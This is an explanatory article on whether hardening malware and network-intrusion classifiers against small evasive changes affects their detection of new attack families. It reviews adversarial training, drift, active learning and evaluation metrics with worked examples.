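# Resistance to small perturbations and detection of new attack families in security classifiers

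## What are the two failures, and what exactly is the claimed trade-off?

A security classifier is a program that sorts items into harmless and malicious. Malware detectors sort files and apps, and network-intrusion detectors sort records of traffic between computers. Most recent classifiers use machine learning, in which developers train a model on many labelled examples instead of writing every rule by hand. A trained classifier can miss an attack for two reasons. The attacker may have slightly altered a known attack until it passes, or the attack may be of a kind that was not in the training examples. Defenders can harden a classifier against slight alterations, but it is an open question whether this makes the classifier worse at catching new kinds of attack. That question includes narrower claims that need different evidence.

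### From file to verdict

Suppose a program file arrives as an email attachment. Software converts this file, the sample $z$, into a fixed-length list of numbers, $x = \varphi(z)$. These numbers, called features, record such things as the file's size, the text fragments in it and details of its digital signature. The model turns the features into a single score $s(x)$, and the system raises an alarm if the score is at least a chosen threshold $t$.

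*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 3.2 million files in which each Windows program is represented by 2,568 numbers. A file is labelled malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flag it, and harmless if none does on a repeat scan a month or more after the file first appeared, so the labels are a consensus of other detectors. The researchers trained a model built from many decision trees on a year of files and tested it on files from the following twelve weeks. At a threshold where 1% of harmless files raised an alarm, the model detected 94.48% of the malicious ones. The test included 303,000 files of each kind, so the model produced roughly 3,000 false alarms and missed 17,000 malicious files.

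Lowering the threshold would catch some of those misses but add false alarms, so researchers usually compare detectors at a fixed false-positive rate, often 1%. If training meant to harden a detector also raises the scores of harmless files, the threshold has to rise to keep that rate fixed, and some attacks that scored just above the old threshold will go undetected.

### One family, three situations

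*ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) defines a malware family as a collection of malicious files that come from the same source code. In network attacks, a family shares a method or behaviour, such as port scanning, in which an attacker probes a machine for open services. For example, an invented ransomware family called Tallow encrypts a victim's documents. A detector has several hundred Tallow files in its training data and a threshold of 0.80, and it gives an ordinary Tallow file a score of 0.97.

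Tallow's author now adds harmless content to the program. The code that encrypts documents still works, but the program's features look more like those of ordinary software, so the score drops to 0.62 and the file passes. Researchers call a limited change like this a perturbation, and perturbation robustness is how well a classifier keeps detecting known attacks after such changes. If the defender had trained the classifier on examples with added content, the score might have stayed at 0.90.

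Some months later the malware author switches to a disguise that the defender never trained against. This is a new evasion technique applied to an old attack, and the defender may well have hardened the detector against other techniques. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) hardened seven Android malware detectors against half of a fixed stock of program modifications, then let the attacker draw on more and more of the stock. When the attacker used only the half that the defenders had trained on, an average of 8.7% of the malware got past the detectors. With the whole stock, the average rose to 91.3%. The test was severe because the attacker had full access to the detectors, but they had resisted the same attacker well when it used only familiar modifications.

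Then an unrelated group releases Quern, a program that steals saved passwords. Quern shares no code with Tallow, and its developers have not tried to disguise it. It scores 0.30 because little in its features resembles the malware in the training data. Quern is a new family, meaning one with no examples in the training data. Joyce and colleagues tested their EMBER2024 detector on 75 such families and concluded that it coped well with later versions of known families but clearly less well with new ones. The tests on later versions and on new families had very different mixes of harmless and malicious files, so their scores do not show how large the difference is.

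The literature often doesn't distinguish the new technique from the new family, and "zero-day" can refer to either. *TAD* (2022), a study of intrusion detection, warns that adversarial training may not help much against zero-day attacks. But it uses "attack family" for a group of evasion methods, so the warning applies to Tallow's new disguise and not directly to Quern. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, uses "zero-day" only for attack families absent from training, and notes that other authors apply it to new disguises of known attacks.

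Even with the terms fixed, the boundaries of a family depend on who labels the data. Antivirus companies call the same malware family Andromeda, Gamarue or Wauchos, and a careless labeller could count it as three. A family with a new label can also have features similar to those of attacks in the training set. In Zaro's network data, every detector caught distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target from many machines, without having trained on any. Zaro suggests this was probably because the training set still contained ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which have similar traffic volumes.

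### Changes to the numbers and changes to the program

Researchers study two kinds of alteration. A feature-space change edits the list of numbers the model receives. A problem-space change edits the real object, such as a working program, which changes the numbers in turn. For photographs the two are nearly the same, because the features are the pixels. For software they differ, because the conversion $\varphi$ from programs to features has no inverse. Many programs can share one feature list, and some feature lists belong to no program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets this out formally.

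A network traffic record, for example, may list total bytes, duration and bytes per second, and the third number must equal the first divided by the second. Changing only one of them describes a connection that could not occur. When Zaro checked eight such identities, between 74% and 93% of the altered records broke an identity that involved a changed feature, depending on the procedure. Recomputing the dependent numbers after each edit barely changed the detection results, so the flaw did little harm in that study. Recomputing still did not guarantee that real packets could produce every record.

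Pierazzi and colleagues consider a change realistic only if the attacker can make it, the object keeps its original behaviour and looks plausible to a human who inspects it, and the change survives routine clean-up of the input. These conditions make problem-space tests slower and more convincing.

Robustness to changes in a detector's numerical features need not carry over to changes in the program files themselves, or vice versa. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied a Windows malware detector that feature changes defeated every time and file changes defeated 13% of the time. Hardening the detector against the matching kind of change cut these rates to as little as 3.2% and 5.1%, respectively. But versions hardened on feature changes gained no protection against file changes, and versions hardened on file changes remained fully vulnerable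 to feature changes. A robustness score therefore applies only to a stated set of changes.

### The objective of adversarial training

The main method of hardening is adversarial training: training on attacks that someone has altered to fool the current model, so that the model learns to detect them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as a single expression, which malware researchers have since taken over with small changes of notation:

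$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The pair $(x, y)$ is a sample's features and its correct label, such as a Tallow file and "malicious". The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the model's adjustable settings. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's output is, so it is large when a Tallow file gets a low score. The perturbation $\delta$ belongs to $S$, the set of changes the defender has decided to allow for. In the inner maximum, the attacker picks the change in $S$ that makes the model most wrong about the sample. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over samples drawn from the data distribution $D$. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses the settings that make that average as small as possible. Ordinary training is the special case in which $S$ contains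 only "no change".

If the loss is small for every change in $S$, no allowed change fools the model on those samples. In practice, nobody computes the inner maximum exactly for a large model. Training alternates for a limited number of rounds between searching for a damaging change and adjusting the model, and the result depends on how good the search was. Mądry and colleagues' model reached only 46% accuracy under their strongest attack on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

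$S$ is harder to define for malware than for images, where it can contain every change that moves no pixel by more than a small amount. For malware, it should contain only changes that leave the program working, and no simple formula describes those. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes the full alternating procedure from adversarial retraining, which takes less computation and adds a batch of altered attacks to the training data. Both start from malware the defender already has. *Phantomware* (2026) notes that a small malware collection, or a narrow method of altering it, limits how varied the altered samples can be.

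In this expression, Tallow with added harmless content is $x+\delta$ with $\delta$ inside $S$, which the training covers. Tallow in its new disguise is $x+\delta$ with $\delta$ outside $S$. Quern is a different $x$ that is not in the training data and that no allowed change to a Tallow file would produce. The objective has no term for the new disguise or for Quern, so it guarantees nothing about their detection, but it also does not imply that their detection must get worse. Whether it does depends on how the model's scores for other files shift as training raises scores around known attacks.

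### Drift and active learning

The data that deployed classifiers face keep changing, which researchers call drift. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, attribute it to malware authors, who add functions, modify their apps to evade detection or create new types of malware, and to the makers of harmless apps, who release updates. In their tests on older Android apps, the F1 score of a detector trained on one year of data fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. F1 reflects both false alarms and misses, and its maximum is 1. Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2026), in *FARM*, distinguish label drift, in which new families arrive, from covariate drift, in which known families change their characteristics. Covariate drift is not always deliberate. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*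 (2026) cites earlier work showing that a new compiler version can also alter a family's files. A falling score over time therefore combines the effects of Tallow's disguises, Quern's arrival and changes in harmless software, and these effects can't be separated using the score alone.

The usual remedy is active learning, a cycle of selective labelling and retraining. Each month, for example, the classifier scores the new samples, a selection rule picks a few hundred, and human analysts label them. Developers then retrain the model on the enlarged collection or continue training the old model on the additions. The rule commonly picks the samples about which the model is least certain. Labels are limited because an analyst may need hours or even days to examine one malicious file fully. With 200 labels a month, the method of Chen and colleagues missed 9% of malware over the test years, against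 14% for the best earlier method and 38% for a detector that nobody updated. Selection by uncertainty can miss a new family such as Quern, because its files may not reach an analyst at all if the model is confident that they are harmless.

### Four claims

The most modest claim is that a good robustness score does little to predict how well a classifier detects new families. A researcher can test this without a hardened classifier by measuring several detectors on altered copies of known attacks and on families withheld from their training. The claim is supported if the detectors do well on the altered copies and badly on the withheld families, or if they rank differently on robustness and new-family detection. Zaro ran this comparison on four detectors trained in the ordinary way and found a wide gap. None of those detectors had been hardened, so the result cannot show that hardening causes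 such a gap. If this claim alone is true, developers can keep hardening their classifiers as long as they report both scores.

The claim that hardening *lowers* detection of new families is causal, so testing it requires training the same classifier on the same data with and without hardening. Quern must be absent from both training sets, and both thresholds must be set to the same false-positive rate. If the hardened version catches fewer Quern files, that supports the claim. But hardening may reduce accuracy across the board, so the two versions must also be compared on unaltered Tallow files. If the hardened version loses as much accuracy there, the loss is general and unrelated to novelty. A detector could also be equally poor at catching new families before and after hardening, in which case its robustness score would be misleading but hardening would have done no harm.

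A third possibility is that hardening slows learning once analysts have labelled examples of the new attack. To test this, the researcher gives both versions of the detector the same labelled Quern files and compares recovery time, meaning the time or the number of labels that each needs to reach a set detection rate. A hardened detector that begins at 10% will reach 90% later than an unhardened one that begins at 40%, even if both improve at the same pace, so the delay would reflect lower initial detection and not slower learning. Both versions need the same labels because, if a selection rule sent analysts fewer Quern files for one of them, the difference in recovery time would partly reflect that rule.

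The remaining claim is the reverse, that learning new attacks weakens the hardening. The test is to measure how often altered Tallow files get past a hardened detector, update the detector on Quern, and measure again. A higher attack success rate after the update would support the claim, if the attack itself has not improved in the meantime. Avoiding slow learning may even make lost hardening more likely, and vice versa. A model that changes readily could learn Quern within days but lose its resistance to altered Tallow files, while a model that changes little could keep that resistance but learn Quern late.

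One experiment shows why the claims need to be judged separately. McFadden and colleagues tested their Android detectors on three years of later apps. Adversarial training slightly raised the average F1 score, from 26.7 to 29.5 out of 100, which gives no sign of harm to later detection. When the team then updated the hardened detectors every month by ordinary active learning, a fixed attacker's success rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%, as would be expected if learning weakens hardening. The F1 result is only indirect evidence about new families, because the later malware also included altered versions of old ones.

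## How is each failure measured, and how can they be told apart?

A score on later malware mixes the two failures, so studying one requires a test that excludes the other. This is fairly easy in the laboratory, where the experimenter decides what to alter and what to withhold. It is much harder to work out which failure caused a single miss in live data.

### Detection of altered attacks

The usual measure of evasion is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of initially detected attacks that pass as harmless after alteration. Let $M$ be the malicious test samples, $s$ the detector's score, $t$ its threshold and $a(x)$ the altered version that attack $a$ makes of sample $x$. Then

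$$\mathrm{ASR}(a)=\frac{\#\{x\in M:\ s(x)\ge t \text{ and } s(a(x))<t\}}{\#\{x\in M:\ s(x)\ge t\}}$$

The denominator of the attack success rate leaves out attacks that the detector missed from the start. If a detector catches only half of all malware but loses none of that half to alteration, the attack success rate is 0%. It helps to also report the share of all malware that the detector still catches after alteration.

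Real attackers can use whichever method works on a given file. A stricter test therefore counts a file as evading the detector if any attack tried gets it through. Suppose a detector catches 1,000 files, then one attack gets 80 of them through and another gets 120 through, with 50 files common to both groups. The attacks' separate success rates are 8% and 12%, but the worst-case rate is 15%, because 150 different files get through under at least one attack.

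A failed attack shows only that one search did not find a way to evade the detector. An attacker might be able to add any of 10,000 pieces of harmless content to a file, 40 of which would bring its score below the threshold. Trying 50 pieces at random would give about an 18% chance of success, and trying 1,000 would give a chance of over 98%. Across many such files, the short search would make the detector look 82% robust and the long one less than 2% robust. Some defences also make the search harder without removing the weak points, so a fair test uses an attack adapted to the defence. McFadden and colleagues saw evasion rise when their attacker drew on the whole stock of modifications. The detectors stayed the same, so the rise came from the attack alone.

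Certified detection avoids the dependence on a search. A sample counts as certified if there is a mathematical proof that no change in the stated set $S$ can bring its score below the threshold. Attacks and proofs then bracket the true figure from two sides:

$$\text{certified share}\ \le\ \text{true worst case over } S\ \le\ \text{share surviving all attacks tried}$$

The gap between the two ends can be wide because a proof may fail for a sample whose classification no attack can change. Like any robustness score, a certificate covers only $S$.

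### Detection of new families

Researchers measure detection of a new family by removing all its samples from the training data, training the detector, setting the threshold on harmless files and counting how many of the withheld samples raise an alarm. Repeating this for each family is called leave-one-family-out testing. Averaging the rates across families gives a family of 100 files the same weight as one of 10,000, while pooling all the files means one large family can largely determine the overall rate.

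The procedure can still be too easy, because a withheld family from 2014 may have relatives from 2016 in the training data, which no defender in 2014 could have had. In *CADE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues reduced this problem by also splitting their Android malware by creation date. They withheld each of eight families in turn, trained on the older 80% of the data and excluded any feature that appeared only in the test files.

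Many malware studies split their data at random, which usually puts at least one sample of every family into the training set. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed how much this can matter for Drebin, an Android malware detector that uses features such as the permissions an app requests. On 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, Drebin's F1 score was 0.91 with a random split, but 0.58 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years. This gap can't be attributed to new families alone, because the random split also gave Drebin training examples from all three years instead of one, and the later malware included changed versions of old families.

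Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a realistic test:

- All training samples must be older than all test samples.
- The harmless and malicious samples in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by the version of Android they were written for.
- The test data must contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android apps of that time.

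The last rule has a large effect on F1. Drebin, trained on data that was 90% malware, scored 0.45 on test data with 10% malware and 0.94 on test data with 90%. It detected nearly the same share of malware in both tests, but the second had fewer harmless apps and so produced fewer false alarms. The first rule depends on trustworthy dates, which are not always available. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* discarded about 10% of its Windows samples because the date inside the file did not fit the date it was first submitted for scanning.

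To compare detectors over a long test, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced area under time (AUT). If $f(k)$ is the detector's score in test period $k$ and there are $N$ periods, then

$$\mathrm{AUT}(f,N)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f(k+1)+f(k)}{2}$$

The sum averages each pair of neighbouring periods and then averages the results. The score $f$ can be F1, the share of malware detected or another measure between 0 and 1. A detector that scores 1 in every period has an AUT of 1. A detector with monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 has an AUT of 0.7, the same as one that scores 0.7 in all three months, although only the first is getting worse.

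This happens with real detectors too. In the 2018 study, a neural network using Drebin's features beat Drebin over two years, by 0.64 to 0.58. In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) followed both methods for four years on a larger set of apps and found them almost level, with Drebin at 0.50 and the network at 0.49. The network was ahead in the second year, by 0.55 to 0.51, and behind in the third, by 0.35 to 0.39. A claim that one method ages better than another therefore needs a stated period. To see how much of a decline in AUT new families caused, a researcher has to sort the later misses by family and count separately those from families that first appeared after training ended.

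### The same false alarms for every detector

Comparisons of detection rates need a fixed false-positive rate. For example, when Kan and colleagues retrained Drebin on data that was 95% malware, its average detection rate over the four test years rose from 39% to 75%, but its false alarms rose from 3,201 to 48,891.

Some studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. But AUROC covers all thresholds, while a deployed detector uses only thresholds high enough that few harmless items exceed them.

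A detector with a higher AUROC can catch less malware at a low false-positive rate. Suppose one detector gives every malicious file a score of 0.70. Of 1,000 harmless files, 950 score below 0.50 and the other 50, perhaps unusual installers, score above 0.80. Each malicious file outranks 95% of the harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.95. But a 1% false-positive rate allows only ten false alarms, so the threshold must be above 0.80, and the detector catches no malware. A second detector ranks 60% of malicious files above every harmless one and scatters the other 40% at random among the harmless files. Its AUROC is only 0.80, but it catches about 60% of the malware at the same false-positive rate.

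This matters for new families because their scores often lie in the middle of the range, as Quern's might. Pendlebury and colleagues also cite earlier findings that ROC curves are misleading when one class is much rarer than the other, as attacks usually are. Even a 1% false-positive rate can be too high, since a network monitor that examines a million harmless connections a day would raise 10,000 false alarms.

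### Speed of recovery

Once a new attack is known, the relevant measure is how quickly the defence recovers. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, use a formal standard called continual adaptive robustness, which some of them had proposed in an earlier position paper. They study image classifiers, and by an attack $P$ they mean a method of altering images. Let $T(P)$ be the time at which the defender discovers that method, and let $K(t)$ be the set of all methods discovered by time $t$. The loss of the current model $h$ is the average, over samples, of the worst result that any known method achieves:

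$$\mathcal{L}(h,t)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{P\in K(t)} \ell\big(h(P(x,y,h)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The standard has three settings: a strict loss limit $\delta_{\text{known}}$, a looser limit $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$ and a grace period $\Delta t$. If the defender discovered any attack less than $\Delta t$ ago, the loss must be at most $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$; otherwise, it must be at most $\delta_{\text{known}}$. If the loss is the error rate, for example, the defender might accept up to 40% for thirty days after each discovery and up to 10% at other times.

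Dai and colleagues describe two simple defences that tend to fail in opposite ways. Retraining from scratch on every known attack can give good protection, but it is slow, so it needs a long grace period. A fixed model designed to withstand unforeseen attacks needs no updates, but it is weaker against all attacks, so the strict limit has to be set more loosely.

Under this definition, the grace period starts when the defender discovers the attack, so months of undetected use beforehand do not count. During the grace period, the looser limit applies to the worst case over all known attacks, so a model may also lose some protection against old attacks. If the defender discovers new attacks more often than once per $\Delta t$, the strict limit never applies.

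The definition also concerns new evasion techniques, since each $P$ alters samples the defender already has. For a new family, one would use the family's own files instead of the altered samples and measure the share the detector misses. Counting labels instead of days is often more useful, because it separates the detector's ability to learn from the analysts' speed.

Yang and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They trained a detector that was highly accurate on one Android collection but had an F1 score of 0.70 on a slightly newer one. They then retrained it with a few labelled samples from the newer collection. With 100 samples chosen by CADE, their system for finding unfamiliar items, the score rose to 0.91, and with 250 it reached 0.94. With 100 samples chosen by Transcend, an older system with the same purpose, it rose only to 0.71, so the selection rule alone can make a large difference.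 The absolute scores probably overstate performance in live use, because the team split the newer collection at random into samples for labelling and samples for testing, and half of it was malware.

### An invented comparison

The following figures are invented. Detectors A and B both operate at a 1% false-positive rate. Both were trained on Tallow but not on Quern. Analysts then give both detectors the same labelled Quern files.

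| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered Tallow detected | 93% | 96% |
| Attack success rate on Tallow | 6% | 35% |
| Quern detected at first sight | 22% | 38% |
| Quern detected after 50 labels | 61% | 55% |
| Quern detected after 100 labels | 82% | 76% |
| Quern detected after 200 labels | 88% | 94% |
| Attack success rate on Tallow after 200 Quern labels | 24% | 37% |

A is far better against evasion, and B is better at detecting Quern when it first appears. Which one recovers better depends on the target detection rate. Only A reaches 80% within 100 labels, but only B reaches 90% within 200. A started lower but gained 39 percentage points from the first 50 labels, while B gained 17.

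The last row matters to anyone choosing A for its robustness, because learning Quern quadrupled the rate at which altered Tallow files evaded it. A still resisted those files better than B did. These results do not show that hardening caused the differences between A and B, because the two classifiers are not matched in other respects and Quern is only one family.

### Finding the cause of a miss

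In live data, nobody has withheld a family or kept an unaltered copy of each attack, so an investigator has to reconstruct what the detector lacked. Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, did this for Android apps from 2014 to 2018 using "oracle" models, which are trained with some data from the future. They trained a reference detector on the first six months. For each later month, they trained an oracle on the same data plus half of that month's apps, and tested both models on the other half. For another oracle, they added only the malware from the training half.

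The two oracles performed about equally well, so changes in harmless apps were not the main cause of the decline in this dataset. Much of the malware that the full oracle caught and the reference detector missed belonged to Dnotua, a family with no samples in the first six months. Adding Dnotua samples to the original training data greatly improved performance over time, which supports a new family as the cause. The full oracle also caught many samples that the reference detector missed from Airpush, a family that had been in the training data from the beginning. The features that mattered most for recognising Airpush had changed between the first month and the later ones, which suggests that the detector missed these samples because the family had evolved.

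The method requires family labels for every month and covers only the five largest of 177 families. It also can't show whether Airpush's developers changed their apps to evade detection or just to fix bugs or add features.

A more direct test is to undo the suspected disguise and score the file again. If a Tallow file scores 0.62 with its added content and 0.97 without it, the content caused the miss. If the score stays low, new functions or a change of compiler may be the cause. If the file without its disguise shares no code with any family in the training data, it belongs to a new family. A file from a new family may also be disguised, so the categories can overlap. Even when the cause of the miss is clear, the developer's intention can only be inferred, because makers of legitimate software also compress or encrypt their programs.

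### Drift detectors

Drift detectors are designed to flag unfamiliar samples as they arrive, before anyone has labelled them. A classifier's own confidence is a poor guide to whether a sample is unfamiliar. A malware family classifier typically assigns probabilities that add up to one across the known families, so a file from an unknown family can still receive a high probability for one of them.

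CADE measures distance instead. Yang and colleagues train a neural network to compress each sample's features into a short list of numbers, with samples of the same class close together and samples of different classes far apart. For each class $i$ the system records the centre, the median distance $\tilde d_i$ of training samples from that centre, and a measure of how much those distances vary, $\mathrm{MAD}_i$. A new sample at distance $d_i$ gets the score

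$$A=\min_i \frac{|d_i-\tilde d_i|}{\mathrm{MAD}_i}$$

CADE flags the sample if $A$ exceeds 3.5, which means the sample is an outlier for every known class. In tests that withheld one family at a time, CADE's average F1 score for detecting the withheld family was 0.96, both on the eight Android families and on three kinds of network attack. Transcend scored 0.80 on the Android families and 0.65 on the network attacks.

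Guldemir and colleagues' FARM system also measures distances in a compressed space, but it allows a family to form several clusters, each with its own limit. They trained it on eight Windows malware families and tested it on eight others. It flagged 84% of samples from the new families, but also 32% of later samples from the families it had trained on.

A flag therefore does not show whether a sample is new or evolved. In FARM's tests the two groups were the same size, and about 72% of flagged samples came from new families. If evolved samples were ten times as common as new ones, only about 21% of flagged samples would be new at the same flag rates. Yang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested CADE on a security company's collection of Windows malware. With five known families and 165 new ones, CADE's F1 score was 0.97. With 15 known families and 155 new ones it fell to 0.87,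 and the main source of false alarms was variants of known families that had moved further from their origins than many of the new families had.

Missed flags are harder to notice. FARM flagged only 20% of samples from vobfus, a family that often installs two others that were in the training data, fareit and zbot. When the researchers retrained FARM without those two, vobfus formed its own cluster. FARM also assigned 104 of 500 later samples of simda, a known family, to the wrong family without flagging them. A distance-based system is thus most likely to miss new or changed attacks that resemble familiar ones.

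*Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) objects that CADE learns its distances separately from the classifier it monitors, so it can overlook changes that matter to that classifier. CADE's performance also varies between datasets. In tests by Guldemir and colleagues, it detected 96% of samples from new families but raised so many false alarms that its F1 score was 0.77, compared with 0.83 for FARM.

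Flagging an input as unfamiliar is also not the same as detecting an attack. *Addressing Malware Family Concept Drift with Triplet Autoencoder* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2025), a forerunner of FARM, assumes that every input is malware, and the FARM tests contain no harmless files either. In ordinary use, a new harmless program may be as unfamiliar as Quern. The 84% figure is therefore not a held-out-family detection rate and can't be compared with one measured at a 1% false-positive rate.

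Any errors in the family labels also affect all these tests. Yang and colleagues left out the Android family Opfake because antivirus products disagreed about whether its samples belonged to FakeInstaller. In a public Windows dataset, they found 8,417 samples labeled as a family called "high", a label that came from misreading the scan result "Malicious (High Confidence)".

Even correct labels can mislead when different families look alike to a detector, as the denial-of-service attacks did in Zaro's data. Chow and colleagues trained detectors on one malware family at a time. The detector trained on early Kuguo samples caught only 37% of later Kuguo samples, while the one trained on Dowgin caught 94% of those same later samples. A test that withheld Kuguo but kept Dowgin in training would show a high detection rate for a new family because Kuguo resembles Dowgin.

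## Are the attacks that detectors miss in practice new families or altered old ones?

Detectors miss both new families and altered old ones, and there is no reliable estimate of the proportions. The studies that come closest to providing one examine recent malware files, a few families that changed over time, and a company's phishing detector. They report serious failures on new attacks and changed versions of old ones, but each could count only the misses that somebody later discovered.

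### Files that antivirus products missed at first

The EMBER2024 benchmark includes a "challenge set" of malware that antivirus products at first failed to detect. The files come from VirusTotal, a website that scans submitted files with about 70 antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues looked up each file's results within 24 hours of its first submission and again at least 90 days later. They found 6,315 files that no product had detected at first but that met the benchmark's standard for malware in a later scan. They kept these files and near-copies from the same week out of the training and test data.

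They tested their classifier on the challenge set and, separately, on 2,709 files from the 75 families absent from the training data. In both tests, they mixed the malicious files with the 303,000 harmless files from the main test and reported PR AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, and recall is the share of attacks detected. PR AUC is the average precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect detector scores 1.

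Unlike AUROC, PR AUC depends on how common attacks are in the test. If a detector catches a share $d$ of $M$ malicious files and raises false alarms on a share $f$ of $B$ harmless ones, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{dM}{dM+fB}$$

With fewer malicious files, precision falls even if $d$ and $f$ stay the same. The fourth column below shows the precision the detector would have if it caught 94.48% of each group at a 1% false-positive rate, as it did in the full test.

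| Malicious files in the test | Number | Share of all files | Precision at equal difficulty | Reported PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 303,000 | 50% | 99% | 0.9971 |
| New families | 2,709 | 0.9% | 46% | 0.8992 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 2.0% | 66% | 0.5722 |

The drop from 0.9971 to 0.8992 therefore combines the effect of novelty with that of having 112 times fewer malicious files. A researcher could separate the two effects by scoring 2,709 randomly drawn ordinary malicious files against the same harmless files, but Joyce and colleagues do not report such a test.

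The challenge set was clearly harder for the classifier than the new families. The classifier scored far lower on it, even though its mix of files was more favourable, with more than twice as many malicious ones. AUROC, which does not depend on the mix, also fell. A random harmless file outscored a random malicious one less than 1% of the time in the full test, but 4.6% of the time with the challenge files. This does not settle whether altered attacks are harder to detect than new ones, because Joyce and colleagues do not break the challenge set down by family, so it may contain disguised versions of known malware, new families or both. They also selected the challenge files, but not the new families, for their difficulty.

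The published scores do allow a rough estimate of how many of the classifier's misses came from the 75 new families. At a 1% false-positive rate there are 3,030 false alarms, so at that threshold or any lower one, precision in the new-family test cannot exceed 2,709 out of 5,739, or 47.2%. Let $R$ be the share of new-family files detected at that threshold. Average precision can then be at most 1 over the share $R$ and 0.472 over the remainder, which gives

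$$0.8992\ \le\ R+0.472\,(1-R)\quad\Rightarrow\quad R\ \ge\ 0.81$$

The classifier thus caught at least 81% of the new-family files and missed at most about 520. It missed about 16,700 malicious files in the full test, so these 75 families accounted for at most about 3% of the misses.

Some of the other 97% may also have come from new families. The 75 families include only those with at least ten files in the test set, and many malware families are tiny. About 16% of the malicious files in the training and test sets have no family label. If the test set alone has the same share, it contains nearly 49,000 unlabelled malicious files, almost three times the number of misses. The test also covers only the twelve weeks after training, and a detector left unchanged for longer would meet more new families.

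The Android files in the challenge set show that a classifier can score well on ordinary files but poorly on evasive malware. On the regular Android test files, a classifier trained only on Android apps had a PR AUC of 0.988, against 0.974 for one trained on all file types. On the 256 Android challenge files, the Android-only classifier scored 0.24 and the general one 0.76. Class balance cannot explain this reversal, since both were tested on the same mix of files, but 256 files is a small sample.

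### Known families that changed

A family can change so much that a model trained on its earlier versions no longer recognises it. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured this for seven families of Windows malware in *A Comprehensive Study on Learning-Based PE Malware Family Classification Methods*. Earlier research had found periods when the families' code changed sharply, and Ma and colleagues used these to divide the files into 1,245 from before the change and 1,880 from after it. They trained six classification methods on most of the older files, then tested them on the rest and on the newer files.

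Every method did much worse on the newer files. F1 scores fell by 27.07 to 69.62 percentage points, and the best score on the newer files was 43.87 out of 100. A method that learns relationships between a file's bytes fell the most, from 80.50 to 10.88. It named the right family for 17% of the newer files, little better than the 14% expected from random guessing among seven families. Two methods that read sequences of machine instructions fell the least. Ma and colleagues suggest that these sequences tend to survive when malware evolves.

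Every file in this experiment was malicious, and the task was to name its family. A program that mistakes a changed Bifrose file for a Zegost one gets the name wrong, but a malware detector that made the same mistake would still raise an alarm. The F1 losses therefore show that known families can become hard to recognise, but they don't measure how many of the changed files would pass as harmless.

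Ma and colleagues also interviewed the head of virus detection at a security company. The interviewee said that malware often evolves, for instance when its authors change how it communicates, but not its core, to escape detection. The company also faced a rapid flow of new families. The interview includes no numbers, but it supports the view that practitioners face both problems at once.

The most direct evidence on detection itself comes from the Android study by Chow and colleagues, which traced most of their detector's decline to the new family Dnotua and the changing family Airpush. They examined the three months in which additional training on current apps began to make the most difference. In month 25 of the data, Airpush was the only family whose detection improved noticeably with the extra training. In months 31 and 52, both families contributed. F1 still dropped in some months after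 they added Dnotua samples to the original training data. Chow and colleagues do not report what percentage of the total decline each cause accounts for.

Their tests with one family at a time show how the two kinds of miss differ:

| Family | Later samples caught after training on its own early samples | Best result after training on one of the other four families |
|---|---|---|
| Revmob | 100% | 7% |
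| Dnotua | 99% | 1% |
| Dowgin | 84% | 61% |
| Airpush | 51% | 19% |
| Kuguo | 37% | 94% |

Detectors trained on any other single family missed almost all Dnotua samples, but Dnotua was easy to recognise once its own samples were in the training data. By contrast, detectors trained on early Airpush samples still missed about half of the later ones. The detectors' false-positive rates varied from 0.4% to 4% of harmless apps, so small differences between the detection figures mean little.

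Airpush also changed in ways unlike the limited perturbations used in most robustness tests. In the first month, one of the most important features for recognising the family was a permission to read the user's accounts. By month 31, the most important feature was a web address for Android's app market, which appeared in 52% of all Airpush samples and in under 1% of harmless apps. Hardening a detector against small additions of harmless content might therefore not help it recognise malware that has evolved in this way.

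The balance between new and evolving families may also depend on how researchers collected their data. In *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two widely used Android collections from the same period and found that detectors performed very differently on them. A result based on the five largest families in one collection may not hold for another.

### What phishing pages reveal about attackers' methods

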